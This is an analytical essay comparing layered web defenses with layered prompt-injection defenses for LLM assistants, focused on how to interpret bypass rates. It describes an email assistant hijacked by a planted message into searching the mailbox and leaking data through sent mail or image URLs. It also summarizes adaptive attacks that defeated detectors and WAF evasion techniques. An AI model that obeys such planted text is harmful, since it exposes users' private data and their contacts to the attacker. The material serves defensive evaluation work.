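# What the measured record of layered web defenses suggests about layered defenses against prompt injection

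## Injection attacks and the layers used against them

In an injection attack, a program receives text as data but carries it out as a command. Attackers have used it against websites since the 1990s, and the people who run websites have spent two decades adding filters, firewalls, browser policies and safer programming tools to stop it. In 2022 a version that targets the language models behind chatbots and digital assistants became known as prompt injection. The companies that build those assistants now defend them in much the same way, with several partial defenses, called layers, placed one behind another.

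The mistake behind injection attacks can happen without a computer. Suppose the organiser of a school raffle reads the winners' names into a microphone from slips of paper, and one child has written "everybody may now go home" instead of a name. The organiser reads this out in the same voice as every other announcement, and half the audience stands up. The child doesn't need to break into anything, because the audience has no way to tell the organiser's own announcements from words the organiser is only reading aloud.

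### SQL injection and cross-site scripting

Most websites keep their records in a database, and many send it commands in a language called SQL. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a nonprofit that publishes web security advice, gives the example of a program that looks up a customer's account balance. The program pastes whatever the visitor typed as a name into an unfinished SQL command and sends the result to the database. This works if the visitor typed a name, but if they typed a fragment of SQL, the database receives a single command written partly by the programmer and partly by the visitor, and runs all of it.

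An attacker who succeeds at SQL injection can steal, alter or delete records, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US government agencies CISA and the FBI. The alert blames developers who mix database commands with users' data, even though a reliable remedy had been available for twenty years.

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is injection into a web page. Pages contain scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser. Browsers keep sites apart, so that a script from one site cannot read what belongs to another. But Medley and West explain in *Content security policy* that a browser treats any code in a page as the site's own. *Cross-site scripting (XSS)*, in Mozilla's MDN documentation for web developers, says the attack is possible when a site both accepts input that an attacker could have written and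 puts that input into a page without making sure that the browser cannot run it.

*Securing the Tangled Web*, an article from Google's security team, describes an imaginary photo-sharing site. When one user invites another to view an album, the site shows the second user a notice containing the album's name. If the first user entered code as the name and the site inserts it unchanged, the second user's browser runs that code with all of the second user's privileges. The attacker never contacts the victim's browser, because the site stores the code and delivers it.

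### Prompt injection and an assistant that reads email

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. A developer who builds a product on a model writes standing instructions, which the product sends to the model together with the user's request and any documents the request concerns. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a model that fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's instructions, and classifies the weakness as a kind of command injection.

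In a direct injection, the attacker types the injected text into the assistant. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) distinguishes this from indirect injection, in which the attacker cannot prompt the model directly and instead plants the text in a document, email or web page that the model later reads on someone else's behalf. Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* describes a harmless case. A man added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a flan recipe in its messages to him, and he then received automated emails from recruiters that contained flan recipes.

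More is at stake with an assistant that can search and read a user's mailbox and send messages in the user's name. When the user asks for a summary of the night's mail, ordinary software fetches the new messages and places their text in the prompt, next to the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model then writes the summary. When a task calls for an action, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out.

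One of the night's messages comes from a stranger and contains sentences addressed to the assistant instead of the user. If the model follows them, the assistant may search the mailbox for private information and send it to the stranger. It may also email the user's colleagues a link to a fraudulent site. Microsoft (2025) points out that such an email would pass the usual checks for forged senders because it comes from the user's account. The assistant can also leak data without sending mail. Its summary can include a link or a remote image whose URL contains private data, and if it is an image, the browser sends out that data when it displays the summary.

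As with the photo-sharing site, a stranger's text stays in storage until trusted software reads it and acts on it with the victim's privileges.

An injection harms the user only if the model follows the planted text and something the model produces then takes effect in the world. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when this second step has a security impact, so the flan example would not qualify. Some layers are meant to prevent the first step and others the second.

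### The web's layers, in the order a request meets them

A request from a visitor's browser first passes through the web application firewall (WAF), a filter in front of the site that blocks requests that look like attacks. Cloudflare, which sells such firewalls, calls the WAF the first line of defense. A WAF usually has little information about the program behind it, so it has to classify requests as harmful or harmless by how their text looks.

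Many programs also filter their own input, and this check can be much stricter because the programmer knows what input to expect. For example, a setting for sort order needs to accept only "ascending" and "descending". A list of the only inputs a program will accept is called an allowlist.

The next layer, escaping, applies when the program hands the text to something that could execute it. Escaping replaces the characters that have a special meaning in code with equivalents that look the same on screen but don't execute, so an album title full of code appears as an odd-looking title. The right replacement depends on where in the page the text will go. Ordinary page text, a link's address and a script each have their own rules, and *Securing the Tangled Web* observes that a large application gives developers hundreds or thousands of chances to apply the wrong rule or forget to apply one.

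Safe interfaces take that chance away from the developer. For databases, the safe interface is the parameterized query. The programmer writes the entire SQL command in advance, with a placeholder for the customer's name, and the program passes the name to the database separately. The database then treats any SQL in the name as text to search for, and finds no matching customer. CISA and the FBI recommend parameterized queries over cleaning up the input, which they call brittle. For web pages, some template systems similarly work out which kind of escaping each spot needs and apply it automatically.

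Content Security Policy (CSP) is the last layer and operates in the visitor's browser. It is a header, a line of settings sent with the page, that tells the browser which scripts and other resources may load or run. Some policies are allowlists of web addresses. Others rely on a nonce, an unguessable token that the site generates anew for each page it sends and attaches to its own scripts. Weichselbaum explains in *Mitigate cross-site scripting (XSS) with a strict Content Security Policy (CSP)* that an attacker who slips a script into the page cannot guess the token, so the browser refuses to run the script. Site owners can start in report-only mode, in which the browser records violations but blocks nothing.

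CSP acts only after the attacker's text is already in the page. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, therefore says that CSP is not intended as a first line of defense.

As a further precaution behind the program, OWASP advises site owners to give each database account only the rights it needs. A login page needs to read the table of users and passwords, but not change it. If its account is read-only, an injection through the login page cannot change anyone's password.

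### The assistant's layers, in the order an email meets them

The stranger's email passes through layers in a similar way. The first is a detector, a classifier or set of rules that labels text as a likely prompt injection before the model acts on it. Microsoft trains its detector, Prompt Shields, on known attack techniques in several languages. How the system handles flagged text is a separate decision. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how the company's assistant, Gemini, leaves out the flagged items and answers from the rest, or blocks the answer if every item looks malicious.

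If the detector lets the email through, spotlighting can mark it as untrusted. Microsoft developed three forms of this technique. The software can put a random marker before and after the untrusted text, insert a special symbol throughout it, or encode it so that the model can decode it but it looks nothing like the developer's instructions. In each form, the developer also instructs the model not to obey anything inside the marked text. Google uses a simpler, related technique, surrounding the content with reminders to stick to the user's task.

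Trained resistance is a property of the model itself. The model's developer trains it on examples of attacks until it tends to disregard orders that appear inside documents. In one version, the model learns a ranking in which the developer's instructions outweigh conflicting text from lower-ranked sources. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) objects that this fixes the ranking too early. It argues that the people who design the whole system should decide how far to trust each source of text, and they usually did not train the model.

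The remaining layers act on the model's output. Output validation checks the model's text, links and tool calls before they take effect. For example, Google prevents Gemini from displaying remote images and has it remove suspicious links from its answers, which blocks the kind of leak that doesn't require sending an email.

Limits on actions restrict what the assistant can do, whatever the model writes. These limits include permissions and the user's approval. In Outlook, for example, Microsoft's assistant drafts an email but leaves the user to send it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends a stricter rule in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The rule, which comes from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text has only the privileges that person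 would have. An assistant therefore could not send mail while it was reading a stranger's message.

Red Hat reports a related proposal by Tim Kellogg that no assistant should combine more than two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or send data out. The email assistant has all three, and they account for most of its usefulness.

Microsoft divides these layers into probabilistic and deterministic defenses. Probabilistic defenses, such as detectors and spotlighting, make an attack less likely to succeed, while deterministic defenses guarantee that a particular attack fails however the model behaves.

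The second label is somewhat questionable. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) applies it to user confirmation and to quick fixes that block a given pattern of text. The software will always ask for confirmation, but a hurried user may click "yes" each time, and a rule that blocks one pattern won't stop an attack worded differently.

### A provisional set of counterparts

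Matched by position and by job, the assistant's layers line up with the web's roughly like this:

| Layer around the model | Nearest web counterpart | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | WAF or input filter | Judges incoming text by how it looks |
| Spotlighting | Escaping | Alters untrusted text before anything interprets it |
| Trained resistance | Safe interfaces, such as parameterized queries | Aims to have the interpreter itself treat data as data |
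| Output validation | CSP | Blocks the effects of an injection that has already got in |
| Limits on actions | Database accounts with few rights | Caps the damage |

The pairing is a working assumption that only measurements can test. Practitioners support parts of it. Red Hat likens filters on a model's input and output to WAFs, and cites parameterized queries as the precedent for separating instructions from data inside a model.

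The comparison in the third row is the weakest. A parameterized query guarantees that the database won't treat the customer's name as part of the command, whereas a trained model has only learned a tendency to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous in general, because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, and developers who expect a fix as complete as the parameterized query may never get one.

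Expert advice does not settle which rows to trust. MITRE gives its top effectiveness rating to designs that remove misleading content from users' input and treat that input as untrusted. David C tells developers to be wary of any product that blocks known bad phrases, since attackers can always find another phrase. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but reading both would do little to help someone decide whether to buy a detector.

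### Why defenders stack layers

The usual argument for several layers is that every layer misses something, and a second may catch what the first missed, provided that the same trick does not defeat both. Layers at different points also do different jobs, so a system can still protect the user when the early ones fail. Microsoft plans on this basis and compares the approach to software security, where engineers have long accepted that programs will contain memory errors and added protections that keep those errors from turning into break-ins. Google also argues that more layers force attackers to use methods that take more resources or are easier to detect.

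On the web, however, extra layers usually supplement a fix for the underlying flaw. OWASP recommends restricted accounts and input checks in addition to parameterized queries, and W3C warns that CSP does not replace careful handling of input and output. If one of these extra layers fails, a properly written query still prevents SQL injection. Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that no foolproof protection against prompt injection exists yet. An email assistant may therefore have to rely mainly on the kinds of layers that a well-built website uses only as backup.

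Which of these layers reduced harm when researchers measured them, and do the reasons also apply to language models? The reason matters as much as the result. Suppose allowlists of web addresses protected few sites because site owners listed too many addresses. The designer of an email assistant could easily make the same mistake, so the result would be a useful warning. If the allowlists failed because of a quirk in how browsers load scripts, the designer would learn very little from the result.

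## How to read a bypass rate

A bypass rate is the share of attacks that get past a defense. Researchers have published such rates for firewalls, browser policies and prompt injection detectors. A rate of 5% can describe a strong defense or a nearly useless one, depending on what the researchers counted and how hard they attacked, so the rates alone are not enough to rank the defenses.

### Three fractions

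A filter's detection rate is the number of attacks it flags divided by the number it receives. Its false positive rate is the same ratio for harmless items. A filter that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so the detection rate means little without the false positive rate.

Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator chooses the cutoff above which an item counts as an attack. Lowering the cutoff raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports detection rates at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. It sets the cutoffs using the same harmless items it tests on. This makes the detectors look better than they would in use, where a company has to choose a cutoff before it sees the items.

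The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, or by the number of goals the attackers pursued. What counts as a success varies. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) counts one whenever a detector lets the attacker's text through, whether or not the model would obey it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that operate a web browser and measured three stages separately. With a detector called SnapGuard in place, one assistant reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the runs that had such a page, but never interacted with it. It still completed the attacker's goal in 24.3% of all runs, because some attacks needed only one click to download a file. Any of these three numbers could be reported as SnapGuard's bypass rate.

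### Laboratory tests, surveys and outcomes

In a laboratory test, researchers attack a defense and count how often they succeed. In a configuration survey, they collect the settings that real sites use, such as CSP headers, and count how many have a known hole. Outcome studies count real events, such as reported vulnerabilities or account takeovers.

These kinds of evidence can differ without any of them being wrong. A survey that finds a hole in 90% of policies doesn't show that attackers got through any of them. CSP is a backup, so attackers can't use a hole in the policy if the site escapes all its text correctly. A policy that withstands every laboratory attack still blocks nothing if the site's owner has left it in report-only mode.

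Outcomes are closest to what a defender cares about, but they are hard to count. Unnoticed attacks go unrecorded, and a fall in reported vulnerabilities may only mean that fewer people were looking for them.

Much of the evidence on prompt injection comes from laboratories. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger sending an email usually has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

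### Base rates

Suppose a company's email assistant reads 10,000 messages a day, 10 of which are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. On an average day, it flags 9.5 attacks and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless messages, so fewer than one in eleven of its roughly 109 alarms is real.

The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. If *p* is the share of messages that are attacks, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

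precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When attacks are rare, the false positive rate matters far more to precision than the detection rate does:

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 99.9 | 9.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 48.7% |

Tests of detectors show the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that scores a random attack higher than a random harmless case about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult, so the choice of harmless cases alone changed its precision threefold.

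Shire and Kim found something similar with harmless prompts on security-related topics. A detector with a nearly perfect score on its standard test flagged about a third of these prompts. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke mistakes, so this rate doesn't predict how often the detector would flag ordinary mail. It does suggest that the detector might flag the phishing warnings a company's IT department sends to staff.

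The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If the assistant silently leaves flagged messages out of its summary, the company's staff miss about 100 legitimate messages a day. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of messages in a task. If the assistant reads 20 messages to answer one question, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of such questions will involve at least one.

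*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that checking only high-value decisions can raise a check's precision by raising the share of attacks among the cases it sees. For example, an email assistant could run its strictest check only before sending a message.

### Repetition

An attacker who fails can often send another email. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 attempts and 98% over 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calculates the 98% figure for a published attack that had 392 tries.

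However, attempts are seldom independent. Suppose an attacker has 100 different goals and succeeds in 1% of first attempts. If every attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts at each goal will achieve about 63 of them. But if attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 99 always fail, the attacker will achieve only one.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a simulated assistant against attacks with five malicious goals. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the chance of all 25 failing would have been less than one in a billion, rather than 20%, so some of the goals must have been much harder than others.

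For a given average bypass rate, the simple formula overstates the defender's risk when difficulty varies. It can understate the risk when attackers learn, because an attacker who sees what failed can write a better second attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successes against several models came faster between roughly the 4,000th and 9,000th attempts, possibly because participants kept reusing a strategy that worked.

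### The denominator

In the same competition, the gap between models depends on whether successes are counted per attempt or per goal. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference. But attackers succeeded at least once on 13 of 37 goals against Claude and on all 37 against Gemini, less than a threefold difference. The per-attempt rate suits an attacker who sends one message to a million people, while the per-goal rate is more informative for someone determined to rob a particular company. The per-goal rate also depends on how many attempts the participants made.

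A bypass rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants held 271,588 chats with the models and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and 8,648 of those succeeded. The bypass rate is 3.2% if every chat counts as an attempt and 12.8% if only submissions count.

Surveys of websites have the same difficulty. Suppose 900 sites copy one faulty policy from their hosting company, and 100 others each write their own sound policy. Attackers can bypass the policy on 90% of the sites, but only one of the 101 distinct policies is faulty. The first figure better reflects visitors' exposure, while the second is better evidence of whether people can write a good policy.

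Comparing two rates is misleading when they have different denominators. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response.

The count of successes can also be wrong if a program judges whether each attack worked and makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each system gives a rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

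### AgentDojo and the cost in useful work

Many published rates for prompt injection come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates email, chat, banking and travel software. Each test pairs a task from the user, such as paying a bill, with a goal for the attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. Ordinary software checks the final state of the mailbox or bank account to see whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection might fool the judge too.

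AgentDojo reports the attack success rate together with the share of user tasks the assistant completes, both with and without an attack, because an assistant that does nothing would also have a low attack success rate. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a detector cut attack success on AgentDojo from 57.7% to 8.0%, but also cut the share of tasks completed without any attack from 83.0% to 41.5%. On another benchmark, the detector stopped every attack, but the assistant finished only 6.9% of its tasks, down from 51.7%. Most of an assistant's work involves no attack, so its users would notice this loss every day.

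Researchers still use AgentDojo widely. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) relies on it to compare 13 models, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* is a ready-to-run version in a public collection of AI tests from the British government. Its results need some care, though:

- **Versions differ.** *SecOPD* (2026) used a version with 949 pairs, 59% of them in the email and calendar setting, compared with 38% in the original. An average over all pairs can therefore change even if the assistant behaves exactly as before.
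- **Some tests were faulty.** Bhagwatkar and colleagues found injections that overwrote information the user's task needed, such as the amount on a bill, so that no assistant could have completed it. They also found checks that failed an assistant for sending one message too many. After they repaired these faults, the share of tasks an undefended assistant completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. CAISI has also fixed bugs in its own version.
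- **The tasks are simple.** *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes benchmarks of this type because the assistant's next step rarely depends on what it has just read. Real email often contains legitimate requests, which makes it harder to separate instructions from data.
- **The stock attacks are weak.** A simple filter that rewrites incoming text brought their success rate to zero in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests.

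Other benchmarks have had worse problems. In Agent Security Bench, the test software gave the assistant tools controlled by the attacker and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the assistant choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defense against any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Many evaluations still use only the stock attacks, which are fixed and written without regard to the defense under test. An adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the defense.

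Attacks tailored to a model can succeed far more often than stock attacks. On AgentDojo, CAISI's strongest stock attack succeeded 11% of the time against a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks that its testers tailored to the model succeeded 81% of the time, on user tasks the testers had not used while writing the attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past twelve published defenses. For most of those defenses, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

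SnapGuard's 24.3% bypass rate was also measured against fixed attacks, and it rose to 78.3% when Zhang and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds of revising the attacks. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check on the page's visual complexity, so its low bypass rate probably came more from the plain look of the test pages than from any ability to recognize an injection.

Anyone reporting an adaptive test should state what the attacker could see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internals, those who see the scores behind its output, and those who see only the output. Attackers with little access can still succeed. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker that received only a count of its successes raised the success rate against one detector from 0% to 28.0%. But wrong information can hurt the attacker. In Debenedetti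 and colleagues' tests, addressing the assistant or its user by the wrong name roughly halved the success rate.

Fixed tests indicate how a defense handles known attacks, which is still useful because many real attackers send the same text to everyone. An adaptive test shows how the defense handles someone trying to get past it specifically. Even a good adaptive result shows only that the attackers in that test failed with the time and access they had.

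### Questions to ask about a reported rate

1. Does the figure come from a laboratory, a survey of settings, or a count of real harm?
2. What counted as a success? The text may only have passed a filter, or the model may have obeyed it, or the attacker may have achieved the final goal.
3. What is the denominator? If the report gives only a rate per attempt, how many of the attackers' goals succeeded at least once?
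4. How many attempts did the attackers get at each goal, and could they learn from their failures?
5. Did they know which defense they faced, and what could they see of it?
6. What was the false positive rate at the same cutoff, and on what kind of harmless text? With the buyer's own volume of mail and a plausible range of attack rates, how many false alarms a day would that mean?
7. How much useful work did the system still do with the defense switched on and no attack under way?
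8. Who or what judged success, and how often was the judge wrong?
9. Which model, benchmark version and attack did the researchers use, and did any figure it is compared with come from the same ones?

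## Web application firewalls and browser XSS filters

A web application firewall (WAF) classifies requests by how their text looks, so it can flag harmless text as an attack. For example, a restaurant's booking form might receive the message "please select a table from the terrace side." The words "select," "table" and "from" are also SQL keywords. A WAF that rejected every message containing such words would block ordinary customers, so it needs a way to measure how suspicious a message is.

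### How a WAF scores a request

The WAF first splits the request into fields such as the web address, cookies and form contents. It then checks these fields against rules, most of which are patterns that match character sequences common in attacks. Many WAFs take their rules from the OWASP Core Rule Set. ModSecurity, a free WAF, commonly uses it, and *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) lists Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare among the companies whose products have adopted it. Version 4.0.0 of the rule set contains 319 rules, 62 of which detect SQL injection.

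Each rule has a severity score from 2 to 5. The WAF adds up the scores of all the rules that a request matches, and blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold. With the recommended threshold of 5, it blocks a request that matches a single rule scored 5, or two rules scored 2 and 3.

Christian Folini, who explains these settings on the Core Rule Set project's website, advises site owners against raising the threshold to reduce false alarms. For some unusual attacks, the project has only one rule, worth at most 5 points, so a WAF with a threshold of 10 could never block them.

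The main strictness setting is the paranoia level, which determines how many rules the WAF applies. Each level includes all the rules of the levels below it. *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) counts 20 SQL injection rules at level 1, the default. Level 2 adds 31, level 3 adds seven, and level 4 adds two.

Folini recommends level 1 for any website, level 2 for sites that hold real customer data, level 3 for online banking, and level 4 only for an organization's most valuable systems. From level 2 upward, site owners should expect to write exceptions for harmless requests that the rules flag, and these exceptions accumulate. Level 4 can require many weeks of this work. Folini warns that if nobody does it, customers will complain and management may switch off the whole rule set.

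The owner can prepare for a stricter level by running its extra rules without counting their scores. Like CSP's report-only mode, this shows which harmless requests the rules would flag before they block anyone.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Floris and colleagues tested ModSecurity with only its SQL injection rules switched on. One dataset contained harmful and harmless SQL queries generated by software, and the other combined SQL injection attacks with harmless requests from real web traffic. At each paranoia level, they set the threshold so that the WAF wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless items, and measured how many attacks it caught.

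They then gave the attacks to a program that repeatedly rewrote each one without changing what it would do to the database. The program could query the WAF up to 2,000 times per attack, and it kept the changes that lowered the WAF's score. The detection rates before and after were as follows:

| Paranoia level | Generated queries, original attacks | Generated queries, adapted attacks | Real traffic, original attacks | Real traffic, adapted attacks |
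|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 63.85% | 34.25% | 92.80% | 59.50% |
| 2 | 66.82% | 45.86% | 85.22% | 42.12% |
| 3 | 61.00% | 39.12% | 75.71% | 31.07% |
| 4 | 61.00% | 39.12% | 75.71% | 30.85% |

At the default level, the share of attacks that got through rose from 36% to 66% on the generated queries and from 7% to 41% on the real traffic. The real-traffic figures are probably closer to what a site owner would see, because the harmless items in the generated dataset were also SQL queries, which ordinary visitors rarely type into a form. The WAF therefore had to tell harmless SQL from malicious SQL, rather than SQL from other input.

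The attacking program could see the WAF's score, which most attackers can't. A real site usually reveals only whether it blocked a request, and its owner might notice 2,000 suspicious requests from one visitor. But ModSecurity and its rules are free to download. An attacker who guesses that a site uses the default settings can practice on a private copy, see every score, and send the site only the finished attack.

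Stricter levels often caught fewer attacks because their extra rules also match harmless requests. To keep false alarms at 1%, Floris and colleagues had to raise the threshold, and attacks with middling scores then fell below it. At a fixed threshold, detection couldn't have dropped, since a stricter level only adds rules and every match adds points. In their earlier test, Scano and colleagues also found that detection fell at stricter levels, from 92.50% at level 1 to 68.55% at levels 3 and 4.

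These results show that an owner who raises the paranoia level and controls the false alarms by raising the threshold may end up with a weaker WAF than the default. They don't show that Folini's advice is wrong, because he expects owners of stricter systems to write exceptions for their own site's harmless traffic, and the researchers tested the rules without such exceptions.

### Retraining on adapted attacks

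The rules contain more information than the standard scoring uses. Floris and colleagues kept the rules but replaced the hand-assigned severity scores with weights that machine learning models derived from examples. On the generated queries at level 4, one model used only 29 of the 62 rules and caught 86.60% of the original attacks, compared with 61.00% for the standard scoring. At level 1, new weights made little or no difference, so the rules available at that level seem to be what limits detection.

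Even with learned weights, the level 4 models caught only 58% to 64% of attacks adapted to them on the generated queries. The researchers therefore retrained the models on a mixture of original and adapted attacks, then used the rewriting program to adapt new attacks to each retrained model. The retrained models caught 80% to 85% of adapted attacks on the generated queries and 93% to 98% on the real traffic, and they performed about as well as before on the original attacks.

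This is a fairly strong counter to the first set of results, because the retrained models faced new attacks aimed at them and did not simply recognize old ones. However, the same program generated both the training and test attacks, using the same set of changes.

The rewriting program had learned to avoid more than a third of the rules, so retraining one model shifted weight to the others. The program could not avoid some of these. Others were set off only by the rewritten attacks, because the rewriting happened to leave traces that matched them. A different program, or a person, might not leave those traces. Floris and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks can still get past the retrained models. Their results are good evidence that retraining can counter a known method of evasion, but weaker evidence that it can counter the next one.

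### When the WAF and the site read a request differently

An attacker can also get past a WAF without disguising the attack. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) began with simple attacks that all the WAFs they tested would normally block. They left the attack text unchanged and altered only the headers, separators and labels that tell software how to divide a request into fields.

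The researchers sent 373,670 test requests through the Amazon (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare WAFs and ModSecurity, all with default settings. Behind each WAF were small test sites built with popular web frameworks, which are ready-made software for handling requests. An attempt counted as a success only if the request passed the WAF and the framework then recovered the attack text from it. The second condition is important because WAFs let through many garbled requests that no site could understand. The researchers estimate that without that condition, more than half of the altered requests might have counted as successes.

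The researchers found 1,207 unique bypasses across pairs of WAF and framework. Of these, 557 used JSON, a common format for structured data; 351 used a format for forms with file uploads; and 299 used XML, an older format for structured data. The researchers had removed successful requests that contained unnecessary changes, so the 1,207 are a list of distinct weaknesses, and an attacker needs only one that fits the target. The 0.3% obtained by dividing 1,207 by 373,670 is therefore not a bypass rate.

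This happened because the WAF and the framework parsed the same request differently. Better rules wouldn't help a WAF in this situation, because it never applies them to the field that contains the attack. A detector in front of a language model would have the same weakness if it and the assistant extracted an email's text differently.

The paper is inconsistent about AWS. Its abstract includes AWS among the WAFs with confirmed bypasses, but its results table marks AWS as not bypassed. The rest of the paper supports the table. In the discussion, the researchers cite the lack of bypasses against AWS as evidence that careful parsing works, and Amazon is not on the list of companies that responded to their reports. They probably tested five WAFs and bypassed four. This makes the finding less gloomy, since at least one large vendor had avoided the problem for the changes in this test.

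The number of real sites that would be exposed is less certain. Akhavani and colleagues examined the password reset pages of 100 popular sites but had to exclude about half. More than two thirds of the remaining sites used the ordinary format for web forms, and over 90% of the sites they checked also accepted the file upload format, so an attacker could choose the format that suits the bypass. The researchers did not send attacks to these sites, so the survey shows how widely the bypasses might apply but doesn't measure how often they would work.

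The researchers also built a tool that rejects requests that break the official format rules and rewrites the others in a standard form before the WAF sees them. Of the 63 file upload bypasses they tried it on, the tool rejected 55, and Cloudflare's WAF blocked the other eight after the tool rewrote them. The tool handles only one of the three formats, but the result supports the diagnosis. Google paid the researchers a bounty, Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and Microsoft was already moving customers to newer rules that address the bypasses. The holes found in the 2024 tests may therefore be closed by now, but the same problem recurs whenever a WAF and a site's software interpret requests with separately written code.

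### Chrome's XSS Auditor

Browser makers also tried filtering attacks in the browser. From 2010, Google's Chrome included the XSS Auditor, which targeted a common form of cross-site scripting in which the victim opens a link that contains code and the site copies that code into the page. The Auditor compared the request with the resulting page and blocked scripts that it found in both, on the assumption that an attacker had inserted them.

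Bates, Barth and Jackson described the XSS Auditor's design in *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (2010). Earlier filters had approximated how the browser would interpret a page. The Auditor examined the page after the browser had parsed it, which avoided the kind of parsing mismatch that Akhavani and colleagues later found between WAFs and the applications behind them.

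A browser XSS filter had to decide whether a script in the page had come from the link, and it did so by comparing text. The comparison could fail if the site changed the text before adding it to the page. *Precise Client-side Protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting* (Stock et al., 2014) tested this approach on 1,602 real vulnerabilities and got past the filter on 73% of them. All 1,602 were cases where the page's own scripts mishandled the attacker's text inside the browser, so the rate may not apply to other forms of XSS.

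Google's security team later reported an even worse result. In a 2018 public discussion about removing the Auditor, Eduardo Vela Nava wrote that the team had reviewed all the internal XSS bugs that had triggered it in the previous three months and had found a bypass for every one. The reviewers were experts who knew the filter well, but attackers could share bypasses, and the Auditor worked the same way in every copy of Chrome.

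The Auditor also sometimes broke legitimate pages. An attacker could put a copy of a site's real script into a link, and the Auditor would then disable the real script, even if the site relied on it for security. Other websites could sometimes detect whether the Auditor had reacted to a page, and so learn something about private content that the browser was supposed to hide from them. Vela Nava also noted that it was hard to persuade developers to fix a bug when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack.

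Google removed the Auditor from Chrome in October 2019, and Microsoft had announced the end of a similar filter in Edge the year before. The Auditor's history is a reason not to assume that an extra layer is harmless. A filter that changes what it inspects gives attackers something new to manipulate, and its reports can make people less willing to fix the underlying flaw.

### React2Shell and the case for emergency rules

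WAFs look considerably better when a serious flaw becomes public and thousands of companies have not yet installed the fix. The WAF then only has to block attacks on that one flaw for a few days or weeks, rather than recognize every possible SQL injection.

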